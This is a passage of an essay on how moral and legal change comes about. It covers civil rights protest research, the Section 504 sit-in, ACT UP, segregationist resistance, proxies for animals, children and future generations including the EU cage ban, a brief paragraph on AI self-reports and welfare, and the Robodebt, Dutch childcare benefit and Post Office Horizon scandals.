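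Presidential votes are also only one outcome of protest. Within a week of King's murder, Congress passed a Civil Rights Act that banned much housing discrimination and made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot. The unrest may have helped pass both provisions, and Wasow accepts that violent protest can win concessions while increasing support for repression.

### Whether white opinion changed for good

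Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, looked for a lasting change in belief, which a swing in one election does not show. The study used surveys of more than 150,000 people, taken more than forty years after the civil rights protests of 1960 to 1965. White people in counties that had those protests were more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action, which gives members of disadvantaged groups some preference in hiring or admissions. They also expressed less resentment of black people.

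Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, found a serious omission in Mazumder's analysis, which had not accounted for college education. Students started many of the protests, and college graduates tend to have more liberal views on race. A college town could therefore have had a sit-in in 1960 and liberal residents half a century later without the sit-in having changed anyone's mind. When Biggs and his colleagues added college education and several other variables, the difference in support for affirmative action fell from 2 percentage points to about 1, and eight of their nine tests no longer gave a statistically significant result. Mazumder had also taken his list of protests from a single newspaper, *The New York Times*, which reported no protests in 20 of the 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960.

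Biggs and colleagues make the stronger case, but the dispute concerns only differences between counties. People far from any protest watched the same television news and lived under the same federal laws as those who lived near one, so the movement could have changed white opinion across the country without the change showing up in either analysis.

*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, 2024) followed 14 movements between 2017 and 2022 and found almost no effect on political attitudes, except from the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. *Weather to Protest* (Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios, 2025) found that those protests, most of which were peaceful, won votes for the Democrats that November, though this estimate too relies on rainfall. Protest may also work without changing opponents'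 minds. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a blog post about another rainfall study, suggests that protest mobilises activists who then persuade others.

### The Section 504 sit-in

In 1977, disabled protesters needed one official, Joseph Califano, to issue regulations for Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Section 504 barred discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, which covered most schools, hospitals and universities. But it was only one sentence long, and it did little until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations defining discrimination. Two administrations had delayed them. Califano, who became secretary of the department under President Jimmy Carter, wanted to review them again, and disability groups feared that he would weaken them.

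On 5 April protesters entered the department's offices in several cities. Califano refused to let food into the Washington office, and the protesters there left after about a day. In San Francisco more than a hundred people, whose leaders included Judith Heumann and Kitty Cone, stayed for over three weeks. Some of them could not turn over in bed or use a toilet without help and had come without their usual attendants, so other protesters looked after them. When officials cut off the telephones, deaf protesters signed messages through the windows. The Black Panther Party, a black radical organisation, brought hot meals.

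Two congressmen held a hearing inside the building on 15 April, which gave the protesters a chance to testify. Califano's representative described possible changes to the regulations that might have allowed separate schools for some disabled children. Heumann replied that disabled people would not accept any more segregation. She also asked him to stop nodding in agreement when she did not think he understood.

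They had unusual leverage. The department could do without the part of a regional office they held, but police could hardly carry out people with wheelchairs and catheters without risking injuries in front of the cameras. Every day of the sit-in also reminded reporters of the support Carter had promised disabled people during his campaign. A group flew to Washington and held a vigil outside Califano's house. On 28 April he signed the regulations almost unchanged.

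Heumann combined a claim with disruption, as Anderson recommends, but she had an easier task than most of the people Anderson describes. Congress had already passed the law, and Califano gave up little by signing the regulations. The universities and bus companies that had to pay for ramps and lifts had more to lose, and they resisted for years. In 1981 a federal appeals court threw out rules requiring transit agencies to make their buses accessible.

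### AIDS activists and the drug trials

AIDS activists had to get scientists to change how they ran drug trials, and the scientists had respectable reasons for their methods. In 1987 most people with AIDS died within a couple of years of diagnosis, and the only approved drug, AZT, cost up to $10,000 a year. Researchers wanted clean comparisons, so they gave some patients a placebo and excluded many who were taking other medicines. The exclusions could keep a dying patient out of a trial that was his only way to get a promising new drug.

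Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in March 1987. Many of its members were gay men with HIV. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, and police arrested over 170 of them. By then some members had spent months learning how clinical trials worked from Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry. They studied statistics and regulations until they could argue with researchers on technical points.

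Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP proposed a "parallel track". Once a drug had passed its first safety tests, patients who could not join the trial could get it from their doctors while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute in charge of most AIDS trials, publicly supported the idea in June 1989. Activists later won seats on the committees that designed the trials. Researchers listened to them because of their expertise as well as their illness, since a researcher could sympathise with a patient and still dismiss his views on trial design.

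AIDS activists also had leverage inside the drug trials. Researchers needed patients to enrol and to take only the pills assigned to them. Patients who feared they were on a placebo had their pills analysed, shared them with others, or secretly took other drugs, any of which could ruin the results. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how activists argued on scientific grounds that trials patients found acceptable would produce better data. Even a researcher who cared only about his results had a reason to agree. In September 1989, activists relied mainly on embarrassment when they disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange to protest against the price of AZT. The manufacturer cut the price by 20 per cent four days later.

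The AIDS activists were wrong about some things. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that people with HIV did not live longer if they started AZT before they had symptoms. Some activists concluded that in the rush for access they had not learned which drugs worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had left ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking the regulator to require a large trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it.

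### Massive resistance

White Southerners who opposed desegregation used many of the same methods. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. Two years later 101 Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling, and Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called for "massive resistance". White parents said in testimony and in letters to newspapers that they feared for their children's safety and education, and many were presumably sincere. The Citizens' Councils, which may have had 250,000 members at their height, organised boycotts and pressed employers to sack black campaigners. Virginia closed schools in three districts in 1958 to avoid admitting black pupils, and Prince Edward County had no public schools from 1959 to 1964.

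Opponents of school desegregation largely won for the first ten years after Brown v. Board of Education. In the school year that ended in 1964, only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The proportion rose quickly once courts demanded results and the federal government threatened to withhold money from segregated schools.

Nothing in the research on protest suggests that it works only for people with a just complaint. Wasow thinks his model may fit egalitarian movements better than those that defend a hierarchy. But *When do protests affect policy?* used rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, and found that large rallies in 2009 increased the Republican vote the next year.

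### Telling a true complaint from a false one

One test of a complaint is whether the people making it would accept their own rule in reverse. The test must swap people's positions as well as the words of the rule, because segregationists could say that their rule was already symmetrical, since white children could not attend black schools either. In Clarendon County, South Carolina, where black parents brought one of the cases that led to *Brown*, the schools spent $179 on each white pupil in 1949–50 and $43 on each black pupil. White parents would not have accepted $43 for their own children. The Section 504 protesters easily pass this test, because anyone may one day need a ramp.

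Imagining the roles reversed exposes special pleading but does not work on fanatics. The British philosopher R. M. Hare conceded in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that a sufficiently fanatical Nazi could agree that others should kill him if he turned out to be Jewish. Few segregationists were that consistent, so this is a bigger problem for moral theory than it was in practice in South Carolina. People can also choose which facts to keep fixed when they imagine the exchange, as Thornwell did with the Golden Rule.

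Another test is whether a claim survives open questioning. The manifesto of 1956 said that the Court was destroying "amicable relations" between the races, which black Southerners were in a good position to confirm or deny. In Yazoo City, Mississippi, 53 black residents signed a petition for desegregated schools in 1955. The local Citizens' Council published their names in a newspaper, employers and shopkeepers retaliated, and nearly all of them withdrew. In 1956 an Alabama court barred the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and it stayed out for eight years. By punishing black Southerners whoEchallenged segregation, its defenders failed to show that their claim could survive questioning. The AIDS activists who changed their minds after the Concorde trial, by contrast, accepted evidence against their earlier view.

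This test is better at showing how people hold a belief than whether it is true. ACT UP members sometimes shouted down officials, but that did not make them wrong about the trials. A person with a true complaint may also do badly under questioning if she lacks the words for it, as Carmita Wood did, or if the questioners share a prejudice against her.

Listeners can also look at which way people move when they are free to leave, as Anderson does with movement between South and North. New Kent County, Virginia, let families choose between its two schools from 1965. In three years no white child chose the black school, and 115 black children were attending the formerly white one by 1967. The other 85 per cent of black pupils stayed, but their families would have risked jobs and homes by switching schools, so that figure is no better evidence of contentment than the low count of fugitive slaves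 in the 1850 census.

When courts ordered desegregation, many white families also left, for private academies or the suburbs, so by this test they too were escaping something. Leaving shows which arrangement people prefer, and people who have lost a privilege often prefer the old one. To tell the cases apart, we need to ask whether each group would accept the arrangement it wanted if the positions were reversed. The black families in New Kent wanted to enter a school that white children could go on using. Many of the white families who left wanted schools that kept black children out, and would not have accepted the same exclusion themselves.

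Applying any of these tests requires judgment. For example, the supervisors in Prince Edward County had closed the schools and could have reopened them at any time. They did so in 1964, after the Supreme Court ruled against them.

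## Moral change for those who could neither speak nor fight

Animals and people not yet born cannot speak for themselves, whereas black and white Southerners all could, though on very unequal terms. Members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, discussed Anderson's account of abolition online. One objected that if a group's treatment can improve only through its own mass resistance, then animals, children and future generations have no hope. But many countries have laws that protect animals, children and the environment, without any mass revolt by those protected.

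Anderson argues that the powerful seldom learn without contention, which allows for exceptions. The objection is a bigger problem for the stronger claim that moral correction happens only when victims have voice or leverage. A single case would refute that claim if the victims had neither and people stopped treating the wrong as acceptable.

Much environmental law fits the pattern of the wronged speaking for themselves, because pollution harms people who can complain about it. In December 1952 smog killed at least 4,000 people in London, and Parliament, whose members had breathed the smog too, passed the Clean Air Act less than four years later.

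### Martin's Act and the animals it left out

Animals are a better example. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP for Galway, persuaded Parliament to pass one of the first national laws against cruelty to animals. Martin's Act made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle, sheep and donkeys "wantonly and cruelly". Magistrates could fine offenders up to £5 and imprison those who did not pay. The Act did not protect dogs, cats or poultry, and people could still kill any animal for food.

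Animals could not complain to a magistrate, so Martin brought cases himself. In June 1824 he and other reformers met in a London coffee house and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Wilberforce was there, and his fellow abolitionist Buxton chaired the meeting. The society sent inspectors to markets and slaughterhouses and prosecuted about sixty cases in its first year. Its first secretary, the clergyman Arthur Broome, went to prison for the debts it ran up.

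The Act seems to be a case of legal change for victims without voice or leverage. Parliament had no reason to fear a revolt by horses. A horse can kick, and an exhausted one costs its owner money, but both had been true for thousands of years without producing a law. The change has also lasted, and someone who sees a man beating a horse in London today will probably think it wrong and may well report him.

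But people now kill far more animals than they did in 1822. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. The law often leaves out the animals farmers kill most. In the United States, chickens make up more than nine in ten of the land animals slaughtered for food, but the Department of Agriculture does not apply the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act to poultry.

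In the earlier model, concern for animals (w) has been strong enough to end practices from which people gained little (G). Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835, and few voters minded losing it. That concern has had much less effect on the production of cheap meat and eggs, which most people buy.

### Europe's unfinished cage ban

The European Union banned bare battery cages for hens in 2012. Farmers can still use "enriched" cages, which have a nest and perches. These give each hen at least 600 square centimetres of usable space, almost the area of a sheet of A4 paper, according to G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that about 135 million hens, or 34.5 per cent of the EU's flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025.

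Nearly 1.4 million people signed "End the Cage Age", a formal petition to the European Commission known as a European Citizens' Initiative. In June 2021 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the animals named in the petition, but it missed that date. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos cites a Financial Times report that the Commission dropped the plan in September 2023, when a draft assessment estimated that the ban would raise farming costs by about 15 per cent.

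The campaigners sued the Commission, which argued at a hearing in March 2026 that its timetable had been indicative and not binding (The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*). On 25 November the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act by not setting a new timetable (The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*). The court set no deadline for a law, and the Commission could still appeal or, in theory, withdraw its promise. dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission wegen Untätigkeit bei Käfighaltung verurteilt* (2026) describes the Commission's plans at the time of the ruling as uneven.

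| Animals | The Commission's plans in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laying hens and meat chickens | Proposal due by the end of the year |
| Pigs | Proposal due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quail | No timetable, according to campaigners |

The poultry proposal was due on 9 December. A leaked draft would give existing egg producers twelve years to convert, possibly until 2040. The European Parliament and national governments would first have to approve it, which could take a year to eighteen months, according to Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026). Farmers usually slaughter laying hens before the age of two, so at least six generations could pass through the cages in those twelve years.

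The draft also contains an estimate that the reforms would add about 0.53 per cent to the price of eggs. Campaigners cite a 2023 survey in which 89 per cent of Europeans opposed keeping animals in individual cages (Europa Press' *La Justicia europea insta a Bruselas a poner fecha para su propuesta*). Answering a survey requires no commitment, and hens are mostly kept in shared cages, but so large a majority should be willing to pay half a per cent more for eggs. Egg producers face a much larger bill of €10 billion or more across the EU, according to industry estimates reported by Infobae. They are also far better organised than people who buy eggs. Europeans seem to have changed their beliefs faster than their laws, and the treatment of many hens has not yet changed.

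### The children who testified

Children are a much weaker counterexample, because child workers had some voice. In 1832 a House of Commons committee under the Tory MP Michael Sadler took evidence on a bill to limit children's working day to ten hours. Many of the witnesses were workers, most of them adults describing their own childhoods. Elizabeth Bentley, aged 23, said that she had started in a Leeds flax mill at age six and worked from five in the morning until nine at night when the mill was busy. She said that overseers strapped girls who fell behind, and that she had begun to grow crooked at about thirteen from pulling heavy baskets. Employers dismissed several workers who had given evidence.

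Mill owners complained that Sadler had heard mainly from his own side and had not put the witnesses on oath. These were fair criticisms, and the Commons voted by a majority of one to send a royal commission to the factory towns. Sadler's allies expected a whitewash, and crowds of factory children marched in protest. But the commissioners also concluded that children were working long enough to damage their health. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules.

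Adult workers supported the campaign to limit children's hours in the mills partly because they wanted a ten-hour day for themselves and hoped that mills could not run longer without children. Their organisation gave the children leverage, but it also gave opponents grounds for saying that the men were hiding behind the children.

Children have occasionally had leverage of their own. In July 1899, New York newsboys refused to sell the *World* and the *Journal*, whose owners had raised the wholesale price during the war with Spain and kept it up afterwards. After two weeks the owners kept the higher price but agreed to buy back unsold copies.

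The history of child labour supports the claim it was supposed to refute. It also shows that testimony can help even when it comes years later. Bentley was 23 when she described what had started when she was six, and Parliament could still help the children who had taken her place. Babies too young to remember their treatment cannot testify about it later, and neither can animals.

### A commissioner for people not yet born

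Future people's testimony will come too late for anyone alive now to act on it. Wales has tried to represent them through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The Act also created a commissioner to look after the interests of people not yet born. The commissioner can review a public body's work and make recommendations, but the body may reject them if it explains why.

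Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a plan to spend more than £1 billion on a motorway around Newport. A planning inspector recommended building it, but Mark Drakeford, the head of the Welsh government, rejected it in June 2019 because of its cost and environmental impact. Howe's arguments may have helped, but living people had campaigned for years to save the wetlands along the route, and living taxpayers would have paid for the road. In *No Time to Lose* (2025), the Auditor General for Wales found that the Act had influenced public bodies but was not driving the system-wide change that legislators had intended.

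The Welsh example does not show that future people can do without voice or leverage. The commissioner has influenced some decisions, but mostly alongside people who wanted the same thing for themselves. A harder case would be one in which her influence led living people to give up a lot that they wanted to keep.

### Standing without the power to help or hurt

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that modern morality has changed fundamentally. Under a morality of reciprocity, people owe consideration to those who can help or hurt them. Under what they call a subject-centred morality, a being has standing because of its own capacities, such as the ability to suffer or respond to reasons. They argue that many people now hold the subject-centred view, and cite as evidence laws against animal cruelty and blood sports, the ban on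 research with great apes in some countries, and government spending on severely disabled people who will never repay it.

Buchanan and Powell think natural selection alone cannot explain this. Early human groups lived partly by exploiting animals, so a group that gave animals moral standing would have lost out to its rivals. They also doubt that the strong benefit from including the weak. Philip Kitcher had argued in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that extreme inequality cannot last long when the poor and oppressed gain more and more technology for violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell reply that animals cannot retaliate and are still profitable to exploit, while neglecting the world's poorest people mostly harms those people. *Moral Teleology* has a similar difficulty with animals. It attributes wider moral status partly to the growth of societies, which admits more individuals to the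 benefits of cooperation, but farmed animals such as caged hens gain little from cooperating with farmers.

The education of disabled children offers some of the best evidence of moral change for those who could neither speak nor fight, because it is expensive and the change has lasted. Until the early 1970s, Pennsylvania let its schools turn away children they considered uneducable. A parents' association sued, and in a 1972 settlement the state agreed to give every child with an intellectual disability a free public education. Congress extended a similar right to the whole country three years later. The children could do very little to speak for themselves or put pressure on the state. Their parents could do both, and they bore much of the harm themselves, unlike people who campaign for hens.

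Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect traces of predators in the water while developing. They suggest that humans become more hostile when they grow up among signs of violence, disease or fierce competition for scarce resources. A more generous morality can develop where these threats are weak and where markets and other institutions reward dealing peacefully with strangers. They cite experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and people from societies with developed markets tended to make fairer offers.

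On this account, moral gains can also disappear if the threats return or if leaders persuade people that the threats have returned. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany that contained instructions for schools to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Thornwell, the South Carolina preacher, had instead applied the rule to slaves but weakened what it required.

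Buchanan and Powell's theory is more convincing about hostility between human groups than about animals. The richest and safest societies in history built the factory farms. Their citizens could afford to treat animals better than anyone had before, but they mostly used the money to eat more of them. Buchanan and Powell say only that security makes inclusion possible, so this does not refute them, but it does mean that security can increase the harm people do to animals as well as their concern for them.

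Buchanan later described the widespread use of open-ended moral reasoning, like inclusive morality, as something of a luxury good. *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* disputes this. The history of Saint-Domingue supports the objection, since freed people there worked out their own ideas of freedom during a war. But they were reasoning about wrongs done to themselves. Animals and future people depend on the concern of others, which may well need more favourable conditions.

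### What proxies add and what they get wrong

Proxies can supply both the voice and the leverage that such victims lack. The cage campaigners gathered 1.4 million signatures and won in court. They have also pressed food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Many companies promised to do so by the end of 2025, and the average transition was 79 per cent on one campaign group's tracker, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. In The Brussels Times' *The EU's Livestock Strategy*, the federation Eurogroup for Animals claims that the Commission's latest commitments would not have happened without its movement. The federation has an interest in saying so, but it is unlikely that anyone outside the movement would have sued on behalf of hens.

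Sympathetic people can still misunderstand the wants of those they speak for. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals, under the zoologist Roger Brambell, recommended that hens' cages have floors of heavy mesh because it thought the fine hexagonal wire then in use was uncomfortable to stand on. When Barry Hughes and A. J. Black (1973) let hens choose between floors, the hens preferred the fine wire.

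Experiments of this kind give animals a limited way to correct their proxies. Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby (2003) made hens push open a weighted door to reach a nest. Hens about to lay worked at least as hard for the nest as they did for food after four hours without any. Like Anderson's evidence from people who escaped slavery, this evidence relies on what individuals do when they have a choice. But the researcher decides what the choices are, and they don't include leaving the farm.

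People who claim to speak for children can make serious mistakes. From 1869 British charities sent roughly 100,000 poor children to Canada, where most became farm workers or servants. The charities believed they were rescuing the children, many of whom had living parents. Thomas Barnardo, who ran one of the largest schemes, sometimes took children without their parents' consent, which he called "philanthropic abduction". Other schemes sent children to Australia until the late 1960s, and some of those children suffered years of abuse. In 1986 a former child migrant wrote to Margaret Humphreys, a social worker in Nottingham, who began helping others trace their families. The migrants corrected the charities only as adults, and their accounts contributed to official apologies from Australia in 2009 and Britain in 2010.

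Gains that depend on proxies are also easier to undo, because the beneficiaries cannot defend them. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations that could review bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Future Israelis could not strike or vote against the members responsible. A proxy can also get tired, run out of money or accept a poor compromise without suffering the consequences. If the European Commission withdrew its promise on cages, its critics would be angry, but the harm would fall on the animals.

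AI systems may become victims of a different kind, if they ever have experiences that matter morally. They can already describe themselves fluently, but developers train them on human writing and then on how to describe themselves, so it is disputed whether their statements are evidence of any experience. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, interviewed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that its statements about its experience depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the questions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that some self-reports reflect internal states, though not that the model feels anything. In the constitution it published for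 Claude in January 2026, Anthropic said it does not treat the model's reports about its consciousness as evidence of whether it is conscious. That caution is reasonable, but Anthropic also sells Claude's work, and by Anderson's reasoning a company in that position should not be the only judge of such reports.

### What is left of "only"

The word "only" is wrong if the claim is about law. Cart horses had neither voice nor leverage in 1822, and their legal protection has lasted for two centuries. One could defend the word by counting the voice and leverage of people who act on others' behalf, but the claim would then mean little more than that laws change when somebody with influence wants them to.

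Proxies have usually succeeded where the public had little to give up, as with bull-baiting, or where the proxies shared the victims' lives, as the Pennsylvania parents did. Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 fits this pattern less well, because it was expensive and most of the campaigners had never been slaves. Animal Charity Evaluators concluded that the threat of slave revolts played no major role in that vote, though it has archived the study and no longer considers it up to its standards. But Equiano and Cugoano had already told British readers what the trade was like, so its victims had some voice.

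Indian vegetarianism may be a better exception. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39 per cent of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian. Their reasons include ideas about purity and caste as well as non-violence towards animals, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. If non-violence is a major reason, religious teaching has persuaded hundreds of millions of people to give up meat for the sake of animals. That would mean victims who cannot speak or exert pressure sometimes benefit from moral change even when it requires others to give something up. But farmers kill billions of chickens each year, which suggests that such change is rare.

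## What people harmed by automated systems have been able to do

Thousands of benefit claimants and shopkeepers in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain told officials that the state had wrongly accused them of owing or stealing money. For years, the officials trusted their systems instead. Little of the technology was artificial intelligence. Horizon, the system behind the British prosecutions, was ordinary accounting software with bugs. Robodebt, the Australian scheme, applied a simple averaging rule. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data, and it used the model to choose which families officials would check.

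### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits each fortnight from what a person earned in that fortnight. For some years, the Department of Human Services had compared the incomes people declared with the yearly totals their employers reported to the tax office. In 2015 it began raising debts from those totals without checking the details with employers. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

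In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her pay averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefit. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, her calculated debt is 13 × 0.5 × $400 = $2,600, even though she owes nothing.

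Before Robodebt, the department's staff reviewed only about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when they could not settle a discrepancy with the recipient. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. These details come from the overview by the royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

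By January 2017 newspapers had published many stories about people with demonstrably false debts and had reported a young man's suicide. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but officials gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, a false account of what had happened to that advice. He reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

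People could also appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted the method in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department followed the tribunal's decision for each person who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal by the department might have produced a ruling it could not ignore, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

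Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, finally challenged the rule in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. When Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts on averages alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

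### Risk scores and missing signatures in the Netherlands

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, or had left a signature off a form, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It refused payment plans to parents it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax authority's demands for full repayment in such cases.

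From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of why it had given a family a high score. The model directed suspicion at immigrants, but the law and the officials who applied it ruined families over small mistakes.

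In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the decisions one by one and found that the authority was withholding documents. The national ombudsman recommended compensation in August 2017, but the authority refused. That year one of its own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, also wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly, but her superiors set the memo aside.

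González Pérez took the documents to people with more power. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for information, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they and their sources found. The responsible minister, Menno Snel, apologised to the Eindhoven parents in June 2019 and resigned in December. A year later a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 the whole government resigned. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

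### Missing money in British post offices

Self-employed shopkeepers called subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system whose bugs could make money seem to be missing. In 2015, for example, a screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while a worker was recording a delivery of £8,000. She pressed the key again, the software recorded the delivery four times, and the accounts showed £24,000 that she did not have.

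The Post Office made subpostmasters repay such shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015. All but 50 or 60 were convicted and about 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more lost money or their contracts. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the public inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

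Each time, the Post Office insisted that the losses were real and that Horizon's data was wholly reliable (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*). This was easier to insist because English courts had presumed since 2000 that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and shopkeepers could not see Fujitsu's error logs. Yet the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that a number of employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could make such errors.

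Post Office helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, which gave those who believed it no reason to look for other victims. In May 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* told the stories of seven subpostmasters, and by September victims had formed a group, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. One of its founders, Alan Bates, eventually led more than 500 claimants in a lawsuit paid for by a litigation funder, a company that covers legal costs in return for a share of the winnings. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop them. In December 2019 it settled for £58 million and admitted it had got things wrong, and days later the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

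Most of the settlement went on legal costs, and most of the convictions stood for another four years. In January 2024 ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama that more than ten million people watched within a week. The government promised within days to overturn the convictions by law, and Parliament passed the Act that May. The main facts had been public for years, and a public inquiry was already hearing them. So ministers probably learned little about Horizon from the drama, but they saw how many voters now cared.

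### Why some victims waited longer

| Scandal | First harm | Major public warning | Official admission | Years from harm to admission | What broke the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 4 | Two court cases brought with legal aid |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 for the Eindhoven families, earlier for others | August 2017 | June 2019 | 5 or more | A lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists |
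| Horizon | 1999 or soon after | May 2009 | December 2019 | About 20 | A funded group action, and later a television drama |

The subpostmasters were the smallest group and waited the longest. One likely reason for the wait is that Horizon's bugs struck irregularly, so each defendant had to explain a different shortfall. Robodebt made the same averaging error for hundreds of thousands of people, so a court that ruled against averaging in one case had in effect ruled on all of them. An automated system that applies one faulty rule to many people can give them leverage, because they all have the same legal claim, but only if they can find out what the rule is.

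The accusations also damaged the victims' credibility. Ministers and tax officials were already inclined to think that claimants cheat, which is close to Fricker's testimonial injustice, and the computer's figures seemed to justify that suspicion. Juries had no such general suspicion of subpostmasters, who were often well liked in their villages. But after a subpostmaster was convicted of theft, few people would believe their account of the missing money.

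### What the victims have received

Australia first settled the Robodebt class action in 2020, and about $112 million reached claimants in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that this settlement had not taken into account (SBS), and the claimants' lawyers reopened the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people (The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved*, 2026), an average of $3,800 each. People who accept a fixed sum should be paid between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

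The British government had paid £1,731 million to over 14,000 Horizon claimants by the end of September 2026, and 87 per cent of claims were settled. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* also announced a review for people who think they accepted too little. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) blames the Post Office's own approach for a slow and adversarial process. In at least one earlier case, the Post Office had used compensation to buy silence. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that after Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster, killed himself in 2013, the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

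The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised parent in December 2020. It underestimated how many would apply, and parents with larger losses have waited years for a full assessment.

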